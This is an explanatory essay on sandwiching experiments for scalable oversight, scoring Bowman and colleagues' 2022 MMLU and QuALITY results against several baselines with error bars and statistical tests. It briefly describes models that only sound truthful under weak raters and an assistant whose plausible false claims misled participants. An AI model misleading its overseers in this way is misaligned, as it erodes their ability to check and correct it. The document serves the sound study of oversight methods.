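# Which Baselines a Sandwiching Experiment Must Beat to Count as Evidence of Oversight

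## What a sandwiching experiment is and what its comparisons are for

A sandwiching experiment tests methods for supervising AI systems. Researchers pick a task on which an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The name refers to the model's position between these two groups. The ordinary people use the model to try to get reliable answers, with no expert help. Afterwards, the researchers compare those answers with the experts' answers to see how well the people did.

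Sandwiching experiments are designed to study scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task calls for. Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, the training produces a model that sounds truthful, whether or not it is. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity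 for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human rater as fast becoming the weak point in this process, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs, which are harder to judge.

If a model exceeded every expert on a task, nobody could check the supervisors' work. Sandwiching avoids this problem by choosing supervisors weak enough that someone else can still check them. The experiments need to be sound because there is little other evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight methods in production.

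### Cotra's proposal

The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra, who set it out in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used the example of medical advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and its responses to certain prompts suggested that it could use this information to give good advice. But a user who simply asked it about an illness tended to get a continuation in the style of some random person on the internet. This gap between what the model could do and what a user could get it to do raises the question of how people who understand less medicine than the model can get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

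She proposed finding one group of people less capable than the model at a task and another group more capable, then working out how the first group could reproduce the second's judgements. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as professional engineers would, or people fluent in only one language might try to train a translation model.

A sandwiching experiment must keep the experts out of training. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's strict wording of this rule, which bars both the experts and any data from them from the training process. Another commenter worried that the medical problem would be too easy, because one could fine-tune the model on a corpus of expert medical advice. The rule excludes this approach, which might well produce a good medical model but would be useless as practice for a situation in which there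 are no experts to write the corpus.

A third commenter was more doubtful, and compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for but doesn't know the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter wrote that people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution in practice. In this analogy, the non-expert knows something the model doesn't, which is the goal. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps this half of the problem by having a user without software expertise try to get a model to write a product requirements document that matches an intention the user can't fully spell out. Most experiments in this literature drop it, since they use multiple-choice questions, which leave little doubt about what the user wants.

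### Three parties, two loops, two shortcuts

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties.

- The **expert evaluators** have all the skills and knowledge they need to oversee the model on the task, and they make a good-faith effort to do so. Their evaluation is the upper bound on the quality of supervision, and they serve only as a reference.
- The **model** has most or all of the skills the task needs but does not apply them reliably. In a straightforward test it scores well below the experts.
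- The **non-expert participants** understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do it reliably nor oversee a model doing it. Their job is to get the task done with the model's help, and also to build *justified* confidence that they have.

The description of the model depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data, gets it to perform well. They define it as misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone simply asks. So a model can be misaligned without anything like bad intent. A model also has no single level of performance, because its score depends on how one asks, and this complicates every comparison with the model alone.

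The full design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to align the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and then the experts compare it with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly such methods fail. The researchers hope to find methods that let people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, because the outer loop won't be available for a system that outperforms all the experts.

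Bowman and colleagues took two shortcuts in their own experiment, which they call relaxations. One was to hold the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it. The experiment therefore produced answers but no improved model. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success in the full design, because the answers could later serve as training data. That seems reasonable for a method that works very well, but less so for one that gives a modest gain, since the gain might disappear in training.

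The other shortcut was to use existing datasets with known answers instead of live experts. They chose MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. This is much cheaper than hiring specialists, but it doesn't measure how well an expert could have made the model perform, and the expert row in their results consists of published estimates.

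Datasets also make it easy to create non-experts. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested taking people who could solve a task and giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts. Bowman and colleagues limited the time, allowing five minutes for a QuALITY question about a story that takes fifteen to thirty minutes to read. Michael and colleagues, who call their study a variant of sandwiching, withheld the story and showed participants only arguments and short quotations supplied by people who had read it.

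### Four numbers

After both shortcuts, what remains is a group of people answering questions with a chatbot open beside them, and a percentage of right answers. Four such percentages will recur:

- *h*, the accuracy of the non-experts without the model (the unassisted human);
- *m*, the accuracy of the model with no human in the loop (the model alone);
- *t*, the accuracy of the non-experts with the model's help, under whatever method the researchers are testing (the assisted human);
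- *e*, the accuracy of the experts.

The design assumes that *h* < *m* < *e*. If the non-experts are as good as the model, they are not supervising anything more capable than themselves. If the model is as good as the experts, the experts can't reliably mark the result. The method under test determines where *t* falls, and a perfect method would raise it to *e*.

Researchers have to check this ordering because it can fail for some participants or tasks. Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants on each task because that person, working alone, outscored the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources. The model did better overall, averaging 68.9% against 49.9% for a majority vote of the participants. These averages leave out one source, a set of factual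 questions on which the model scored 98.3%. But on Hidden Agenda, one of their tests of spotting deception, the participants' vote scored slightly higher than the model, at 83.3% against 81.7%. An average over all the questions therefore mixes tasks that fit the design with at least one that doesn't.

Suppose that a study reports *t* = 75%, on a hundred questions. Whether that is a good result depends on what it is compared with. If the same people score 75 without the model, the help did nothing. If they score 55 alone and the model scores 80 alone, the help gained them twenty questions, but they would have done better still by copying the model's answers. If they score 55 and the model 65, the pair has beaten both parties, but a mechanical rule for choosing between their separate answers could have done as well. Suppose both were right on 40 questions, only the people on 15, only the model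 on 25, and neither on 20. A rule that sided with the right party on 35 of the 40 questions where just one was right would also have scored 75, without any interaction between them. The score expected from guessing also depends on the question format. It is 25% with four options and 50% with two, and both formats are common in this literature.

### Four claims

Researchers can cite the same value of *t* to support different claims, each of which needs its own comparison. They may claim that the help makes people more accurate, that people and the model together do better than either alone, that the interaction adds something a fixed rule could not, or that the method rewards an AI for telling the truth.

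The most modest of these claims is that the help makes people more accurate, meaning that *t* is greater than *h*. The difference is the uplift. Under Cotra's post, the commenter with the idea about time limits suggested testing whether people supervise better with the tool than without it, as a simpler option for anyone who could not yet attempt real sandwiching. Even this test requires choosing whether *h* is the accuracy of a single participant or of a vote among several, since the two can differ.

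The claim that the pair beats both parties is called complementarity, and it requires *t* to exceed both *h* and *m*. Research on human-AI teams outside AI safety makes the same distinction. An MIT Sloan article on that research uses "augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone and "synergy" for one that beats both the person and the AI. Synergy can't be assumed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of such studies. According to *READY or Not* (2026), it found that combinations across 106 studies did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

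Xu and colleagues found that assistance substantially improved participants' accuracy but barely raised it above the model's own. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed participants the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. The assisted participants' lead of 0.6 points amounts to less than one question on a test set of 122. The improvement also came mostly from participants adopting correct suggestions. Xu and colleagues found no significant improvement where the model was wrong, and those are the cases where a supervisor is needed.

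A researcher may also credit an improvement to the interaction between person and model, such as a dialogue or an interface. To support that claim, the researcher needs to show that answer aggregation would not have produced the same improvement. Aggregation combines the separate answers of people and models, for example by taking a vote or by using the answer of whichever party is more confident on each question. Because people and models make different mistakes, aggregation can beat both of them even if they never communicate. The strength of this baseline varies with the data. When Xu and colleagues chose between the unassisted participants' answers and the model's by confidence, they gained only 0.4 points over the model alone.

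The claim about truth-telling differs because it concerns how the method would affect an AI that learned from it, which high accuracy doesn't establish. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust would score very well because current models mostly give true answers when left to choose, but it involves no oversight. The judge would give the same score to an AI that lied as to one that told the truth. The relevant measure is how much better the AI scores when it argues for the true answer than for the false one, which they call the agent score difference.

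Debate is the best-known method with this aim. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to persuade a less knowledgeable judge, and each can point out flaws in the other's argument. Michael and colleagues, following a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, explain that training AI systems to win such debates should favour honesty as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

To find out what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues ran a version without one, which they called consultancy. The judge questions a single adviser, who argues for an answer assigned by the researchers that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person deals with one unreliable expert and nobody else is there to object. Later researchers have also tried letting the adviser choose which answer to argue for.

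## The 2022 MMLU and QuALITY results scored against every comparison

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment and concluded that people who chat with an unreliable assistant "substantially outperform both the model alone and their own unaided performance". They published two scores for the unassisted people, two for the assisted people and up to three for the model alone, which allows several comparisons. The assisted people score higher in every one, but their lead varies a great deal, and one of the leads on MMLU is small enough to be due to chance.

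### How the experiment ran

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had fine-tuned with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten participants, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, though Bowman and colleagues judged that everyone made a serious effort. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 different questions without any outside help. Both sets were random samples of the dataset's validation questions, which all have four options. MMLU participants had no time limit, while QuALITY participants had five minutes, after which the interface submitted whatever answer they had selected.

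In the assisted condition, a chat window sat beside the question. The assistant received the QuALITY story automatically but not the question, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also reset the conversation, which helped because the assistant tended to make its later responses fit its earlier mistakes. In their instructions for QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues warned participants that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right, and set a target of 80 or 90%. They also coached participants in tactics, such as asking for verbatim quotations and checking them against the story, or asking for the best arguments for and against each option.

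Participants used the assistant differently on the two tasks. MMLU conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning, and they found it useful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting after each one. QuALITY conversations were shorter, averaging 6.3 turns with hardly any resets, and participants used the assistant mainly to find relevant passages.

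Participants saw the right answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues admit that this departs from the sandwiching design, because nobody supervising a system more capable than the experts would have an answer key. They allowed it so that participants could find out which tactics worked. Seeing the answers could also have taught participants the task, so the assisted condition came first. Any learning would then raise the later, unassisted score and make the uplift look smaller. There was little sign of learning, as accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted condition. But this order doesn't protect against fatigue. If participants were bored by their second hundred questions, their unassisted scores would have been lower, which would make the uplift look larger.

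Bowman and colleagues tested the model alone in three ways. In the zero-shot version, they gave it the question and the options and took the most probable letter as its answer. In the 5-shot version, they put five solved questions before the one being tested. In the best-of-20 version, they had the model write out its reasoning twenty times, used the scoring model from its RLHF training to pick the best attempt, and asked for an answer based on it. On MMLU, the best-of-20 version also included the five solved questions, but QuALITY's stories are too long for this. Bowman and colleagues warn that solved questions make the MMLU baselines artificially strong because the solutions come from experts, although the participants saw some answers too.

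Bowman and colleagues scored participants by their average individual accuracy and by the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote among the four they kept. Each participant chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from a guess (25%) to certain (counted as 99%). They split the remaining probability equally among the other three options, so someone who chose B at 60% was counted as giving about 13% to each of A, C and D. They then multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each option, and the option with the highest product won. Under this rule, a guess has no effect, and one person who is certain outvotes three who agree on a different answer at 60%.

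### The scores and the leads

These are the accuracies on both tasks, in percent.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted human, individual average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unassisted human, vote of four | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, zero-shot | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, 5-shot | 61.9 | – |
| Model, best-of-20 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Assisted human, individual average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Assisted human, vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
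| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

(If four people each answer exactly 100 questions, their average has to be a multiple of 0.25. Neither 48.6 nor 75.4 fits, so a few answers are probably missing, though not enough to matter.)

On MMLU, the average assisted individual scored 18.2 points higher than both the average unassisted individual and the zero-shot model. The lead over the model falls to 13.5 points with 5-shot prompting and 9.8 with best-of-20. On QuALITY, the average assisted individual scored 28.2 points higher than the average unassisted individual, 17.6 higher than the zero-shot model and 9.9 higher than the best-of-20 version. Better prompting therefore removes nearly half of the lead over the model on both tasks. Because it does so without any participants, the well-prompted model is the fairer comparison.

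The next table sets these leads beside the ones for the vote. Its top row compares individuals with individuals and votes with votes.

| Lead of the assisted human, in points | MMLU, individual | MMLU, vote | QuALITY, individual | QuALITY, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the unassisted human | 18.2 | 12.0 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
| Over the model, zero-shot | 18.2 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 26.8 |
| Over the model, 5-shot | 13.5 | 16.1 | – | – |
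| Over the model, best-of-20 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 19.1 |

In their introduction, Bowman and colleagues say that assisted people beat the model by about 10 points and their own unassisted performance by up to 36. The first figure is an assisted individual's lead over the best-of-20 model, while the second compares assisted and unassisted votes on QuALITY (86.0 against 50.0). Both comparisons are fair, but a reader who takes the sentence to describe one person with a chatbot will overestimate the uplift, which was at most 28 points for one person.

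Mixing individual and voted scores in one comparison would be worse. On MMLU, the assisted vote leads the unassisted individual by 20.8 points, but 8.8 of those come from letting people vote, which they can do without any AI. The assisted individual leads the unassisted vote by only 9.4. The MMLU uplift could therefore be reported as anything from 9 to 21 points, depending on the pairing. On QuALITY, the mixed comparisons give leads of 37.4 and 26.8 points. The vote's leads over the model are also partly mixed, because they compare four people's conversations with a single answer from the model.

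On MMLU, voting added 8.8 points for unassisted participants but only 2.6 for assisted ones. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points for unassisted participants and 9.2 for assisted ones. A plausible explanation for the MMLU result is that people know different exam subjects, so pooling their answers helps, whereas people who have all consulted the same model share its mistakes. On QuALITY, unassisted participants were close to guessing, with an average confidence of 38%, and pooling guesses gains little. With the assistant, each participant might find a different part of the story. A researcher therefore can't assume that voting helps both sides of a comparison equally. These scores also don't show whether a vote or a similar fixed rule could replace the conversation altogether.

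### Whether the model was really ahead on MMLU

On QuALITY, the unassisted participants were less accurate than the model, as the design requires, whether scored individually or by vote. On MMLU, the result depends on which scores are compared. The participants' individual average of 57.2% is below the best-of-20 model's 65.6% but equals the zero-shot model's score. Their vote, at 66.0%, is slightly more accurate than the best-of-20 model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that under vote scoring their best model substantially outperforms people only on QuALITY.

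Under that scoring, the MMLU experiment wasn't a sandwich, because the four participants as a group knew as much as the model could be made to show. The rise from 66% to 78% may still be a real benefit of combining two equals, but it is little evidence of whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Citing MMLU as a test of oversight therefore requires individual scores throughout and a well-prompted model. The scores are then 57.2 for unassisted participants, 65.6 for the model and 75.4 for assisted participants, which are in the right order and give the assisted participants a 9.8-point lead over the model.

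The human score also depends heavily on who takes part. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, reported a score of 34.5% for workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. That is 22.7 points below the score of Surge's participants, a bigger difference than the assistant made. Bowman and colleagues seem to have missed this earlier result, since they believed they were the first to put MMLU questions to people.

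### How far the assisted people got towards the experts

Another measure of uplift is the share of the gap between unassisted people and experts that assistance closed. On MMLU, the assisted individual closed 55% of the gap (18.2 of 32.8 points) and the vote closed 50% (12.0 of 24.0). On QuALITY, the individual closed 63% and the vote closed 83%. If the gap is measured from the best-of-20 model instead, the individual closed 40% of it on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY.

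These percentages are only as accurate as the published expert scores. Hendrycks and colleagues based their MMLU figure of 89.8% on the scores of 95th-percentile test-takers on the exams the questions come from, such as around 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they couldn't find such a score, they made what they call an educated guess. Bowman and colleagues describe the result as the hypothesised performance of a committee of experts, but it is closer to the score of one very good candidate in each subject.

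QuALITY's expert figure does come from an experiment, in which three new annotators answered each of 367 questions with no time limit and their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Since this is a vote, the closest comparison is the assisted vote of 86.0%, which closed 83% of the gap. But these "experts" were crowd workers who had read the story, so the gap on QuALITY comes from reading time. Closing most of it means that the assistant helped people find things quickly in a text they could have understood anyway. On MMLU, where the participants lacked knowledge and couldn't look anything up, the assisted vote closed half of the gap.

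### The two excluded participants

The MMLU results exclude one participant for outscoring the model. That participant scored 84% without the assistant, while the other four averaged 57%. The participant excluded on QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues couldn't entirely rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading.

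Putting them back raises the unassisted average from 57.2% to (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6% on MMLU, and from 48.6% to (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7% on QuALITY. On MMLU, the average unassisted participant now beats both the zero-shot and the 5-shot model, and only the best-of-20 version stays ahead, by three points.

The uplift for all five participants can't be calculated exactly, because Bowman and colleagues don't give the excluded participants' scores with the assistant, but it can be bounded. If the excluded MMLU participant, who scored 84 without the assistant, scored *x* with it, the uplift is (4 × 18.2 + *x* − 84) / 5. That is 14.6 points if the assistant made no difference to this person and 17.8 if their assisted score was perfect, so including them must lower the published 18.2. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures are 22.6 and 24.8, against a published 28.2. For the MMLU uplift to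 disappear, the excluded participant would have had to score 11% with the assistant, which is much worse than guessing. The exclusions therefore inflate the uplift by a few points, but there would still be an uplift without them.

The five-person vote can't be recomputed, because that would require every participant's answer and confidence on every question. The effect might be large. On a QuALITY question, one speed-reader who was certain would outvote the other four even if they all agreed on a different answer with 42% confidence, and their average confidence was lower than that.

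Bowman and colleagues call the exclusions "a real but unavoidable selection effect", which makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help. But a new study can avoid this effect by giving every candidate a short screening test on other questions, setting the cut-off in advance, and keeping everyone who passes.

The speed-reader's 89% also raises doubt about how hard the other four participants tried. When collecting the dataset, Pang and colleagues gave groups of five annotators 45 seconds per question, most of it for searching the text, and the majority chose the right answer on about half of the questions. Bowman and colleagues' four participants had five minutes, and their vote was also right on half. The people and the voting rules differed, so the similar scores may mean nothing. But having more than six times as long with the text should have helped, and if the unassisted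 participants weren't really trying by then, the QuALITY uplift is too large.

### How much of this could be chance

Bowman and colleagues published their accuracies without error bars. One can estimate them from the sample sizes. If a group gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the squared errors of two separate samples add up. For the MMLU votes, 78% and 66% on different sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is

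√(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100) = 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The observed lead of 12 points is 1.9 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 24 points, so the assistant may have added nothing to the vote or may have added twice what the table suggests.

This calculation assumes that errors follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this for samples of fewer than a few hundred questions because they find that it usually makes the error bars too small. A chi-squared test with the standard correction for small counts estimates that, if the assistant had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Without the correction the figure is 6%, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold either way.

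The model's scores are more precise because Bowman and colleagues ran it on the full validation sets. In the original datasets, these have 1,540 questions for MMLU and 2,086 for QuALITY, which gives standard errors of 1.2 and 1.0 points. The QuALITY standard error is slightly too low, because the questions come from only 115 texts and questions about the same text aren't independent.

The individual averages need more care because the 400 answers come from four people answering the same 100 questions, and a question that is hard for one of them is probably hard for the others. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, notes that when a model answers the same questions repeatedly, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one that treats all the answers as independent. With four answers to each question, it can be at most twice as large. The standard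 error of the 18.2-point MMLU uplift is therefore between 3.3 points, if the four people's errors are unrelated, and 6.6, if they all get the same questions right. Even at 6.6, the uplift is about 2.8 standard errors above zero.

So far this accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, but the choice of people also matters, and there were very few of them. The scores of 84% and 57% imply that differences between people alone give the five-person unassisted average on MMLU a standard error of at least 5.4 points. On QuALITY it is at least 8.1. Some of this error cancels out in the uplift because the same people were scored with and without the assistant. How much cancels depends on whether the assistant helped everyone about equally, which can't be determined from the averages. The results hold for these eight people, but it is much less certain how they would carry over to another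 eight.

Using the same questions in both conditions would have made the study more sensitive without requiring more data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by taking the difference in their scores on each question, so that neither benefits from an easier set. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that this pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful. Suppose the MMLU votes of 78% and 66% had come from the same 100 questions, with only the assisted vote right on 17 and only the unassisted vote right on 5. The standard error would then be 4.5 points instead of 6.3, and the 12-point lead would be significant.

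Bowman and colleagues couldn't reuse questions with the same participants, who had already been shown the answers. They could have had two people in each group answer a question with the assistant and two without it, then swapped their roles for the next question. They could also have scored the model on the questions that the assisted participants saw. Without pairing results by question, a study needs about 215 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 66% and 78%. With 100 in each, it has slightly less than a 50% chance.

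### What it takes to claim that the pair beats both parties

The quotation at the start of this section claims that assisted people outperform the model and also outperform themselves when unassisted. Complementarity requires both. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule for pills that combine two drugs. It allows the combination when, in the wording that FindLaw reproduces, "each component makes a contribution to the claimed effects". Beating a placebo or the weaker drug doesn't meet that standard, because the stronger drug might produce the whole effect.

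Saha, Brannath and Bornkamp (2019), in *Testing multiple dose combinations in clinical trials*, describe the usual test for a combination of two drugs. The data must overturn the null hypothesis that the combination is no better than drug A *or* no better than drug B. Statisticians compare the combination with each drug separately and judge it by the smaller of the two test statistics, so they call this the min-test. It is one of the intersection-union tests, a general family that *Familial inference* (2022) credits to a 1982 paper by Roger Berger.

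Researchers who run several tests normally have to make each one stricter, since every extra test is another chance of a false positive. An intersection-union test doesn't need this adjustment. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains that when every test has to succeed, there is only one way to pass, so a lucky result in one comparison can't make up for a failure in another. If each comparison has a 5% error rate, the combined claim has at most 5%, and usually less. However, requiring every comparison to succeed makes real advantages easier to miss. The exemption also applies only when all the comparisons have to pass, so a researcher who tried individuals and votes against three versions of the model and reported whichever pairing worked would need the adjustment.

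Each entry in the table below gives a lead and its standard error in points. Entries for individuals use the larger of the possible standard errors. The model is the best-of-20 version. A lead passes the usual two-sided 5% test if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error.

| | Lead over the unassisted human | Lead over the model | Both pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, individual | 18.2 (6.6) | 9.8 (4.5) | yes |
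| MMLU, vote | 12.0 (6.3) | 12.4 (4.3) | no |
| QuALITY, individual | 28.2 (6.5) | 9.9 (4.3) | yes |
| QuALITY, vote | 36.0 (6.1) | 19.1 (3.6) | yes |

So the claim holds on QuALITY under either scoring, and on MMLU for individuals. It fails for the MMLU vote, where the comparison with people falls just short of significance, though it would have passed a one-sided test at the 5% level chosen in advance. For individuals, the lead over the model is the narrower one, at 2.2 standard errors on MMLU and 2.3 on QuALITY. An uplift of 18 or 28 points makes the result look more secure than it is, because complementarity depends on that smaller lead.

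The failure on MMLU doesn't show that the assistant was useless to people who could vote on answers. A non-significant result is inconclusive, and Halsey warns biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025) that many of them forget this and treat such results as evidence of no effect. It would be odd to read the MMLU result that way, because its interval reaches 24 points.

The same caution applies to the near-tie between the MMLU vote and the best-of-20 model. The difference of 0.4 points has a standard error of 4.9, so the people's vote could be anywhere from 9 points worse than the model to 10 points better. The sandwiching design needs the model to be ahead, which nobody has shown, but the data don't show that the two are equal either.

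Showing that two scores are effectively equal requires a different procedure, equivalence testing. The researcher checks whether any difference is too small to matter in practice, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains. Generic drugs have to pass such a test. Berger and Hsu's *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* treats it as another intersection-union test, since the difference must be shown to be neither too far above zero nor too far below it. If the limit is 5 points either way, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fit between −5 and +5. For the vote and the model on MMLU, the interval runs from about −8 to +8, so the test doesn't establish that they are equivalent either.

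### Confident mistakes and the limits Bowman and colleagues state

The participants' confidence was also supposed to be justified. The assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY, they were underconfident without help, but with the assistant their confidence was close to their accuracy of 76.8%. On MMLU, they went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident.

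The votes are more worrying because most of their errors came at the maximum confidence of 99%. Bowman and colleagues report that the assisted vote reached this level on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of those, so 16 of its 22 mistakes came with no warning. On QuALITY, it reached the maximum on 89 questions with an accuracy of 88%, and 11 of its 14 mistakes were among them. Part of the reason is the voting rule, which multiplies probabilities as if the participants' judgments were independent. Under this rule, four people who each choose the same answer at 80% produce a nearly certain vote. But the participants had all been talking to the same model, and if it misled one of them, it could easily have misled the rest.

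Bowman and colleagues give this as one of six reasons not to conclude that their method would be good enough for more capable systems. Participants were sometimes highly confident in wrong answers, and sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant made them sound plausible and the participants couldn't check them. Two other reasons are the exclusions and the revealing of answers. In follow-up work, they expected to let participants practise on a different task instead.

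The remaining three concern the task and the model. First, the experiment relied on the two shortcuts, ready-made multiple-choice questions and a fixed model. Second, it drew out only the knowledge that the model would produce when asked directly, and other incentives or tools for inspecting its internal workings may be able to draw out a good deal more. Third, multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had already received supervised training in the task to some extent. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most where people ask a model for something quite unlike what it was trained to do.

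## Beating the unassisted human

A large uplift, *t* minus *h*, can come from a good method or from measuring *h* in conditions that limit people's performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Even when people do improve, the amount depends on how the researcher set up the unassisted condition.

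### What people can do alone

GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, comes with a demanding version of *h*. *All evaluations*, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports that experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored only 34%, even with web access. To raise the scores of such non-experts, a method has to add something to what they could find with a search engine. GPQA's drawback is that the experts disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions, which leaves some doubt about the key.

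QuALITY's timed readers are a lenient version of the unassisted baseline. They had 45 seconds per question and averaged 48.2%, according to Pang and colleagues. An assistant that has read the whole story has a large advantage over someone who only had time to search for a keyword or two, so beating *h* mostly reflects the readers' lack of time.

Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so a control group with web access may be getting AI help. Banning the web avoids this but leaves people with fewer resources than they would normally have. Either way, the uplift is measured relative to what the control group could use.

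A longer time limit doesn't necessarily raise *h*. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds on QuALITY questions and found almost no difference. With a 90-second limit, people who had only the story used a median of 69 seconds, so the time people are willing to spend matters as well as the time they have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, requires developers who publish a human baseline to state how much time people had and what resources they could use. It warns that people without enough time, tools or incentive produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look too dangerous in risk testing and an oversight method look too good in a sandwiching experiment.

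Researchers usually use pay to motivate participants. Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question plus a $0.40 bonus for each right answer, so someone who got 65% right earned most of their money from bonuses. Bowman and colleagues offered their participants no such incentive.

The scoring rule can also change *h* without changing what anyone knows. In the follow-up study *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let people abstain. The rewards at first favoured answering for anyone at least 60% sure, and later for anyone at least 75% sure. Among people who saw no arguments, the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 74.8% to 63.3%, while abstentions rose from 8% to 23%. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was 81% under the first rule and 82% under the second. If abstentions were counted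 as mistakes, *h* would have dropped by more than 11 points.

Practice can make an even larger difference. Pang and colleagues' timed readers scored 39.5% in their first round and 58.4% in their last. The questions changed between rounds, so practice may not explain the whole gain. But later questions should have been harder, because the question writers earned bonuses for defeating the timed readers. Parrish and colleagues found a smaller gain, about four points between people's first ten questions and their last ten. They rotated people through the conditions in a balanced order so that no condition got all the practised participants.

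Screening participants can raise or lower *h*. Removing careless or weak readers raises it and leaves less room for uplift. Pang and colleagues accepted 45 of the 148 people who took their qualification test, and for the follow-up study Parrish and colleagues kept the better-performing half of 32 pilot participants. Removing people who do too well, as in the 2022 exclusions, lowers *h*.

Selecting questions that unassisted people got wrong can also make their accuracy, *h*, look too low. QuALITY's HARD subset consists of questions that most of the timed readers got wrong. With five readers per question, their accuracy on this subset can't exceed 40%. Some of those wrong answers were bad luck, so a new group given the same time would probably do better. A researcher who uses such questions therefore has to measure *h* again with new people.

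### Testing one group twice or two groups once

Researchers also have to decide whether *h* and *t* come from the same people. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used both designs on 396 MMLU questions. In one, participants answered a question alone and then again with a chatbot. In the other, participants used the chatbot from the start, and other people gave the unassisted answers to that question.

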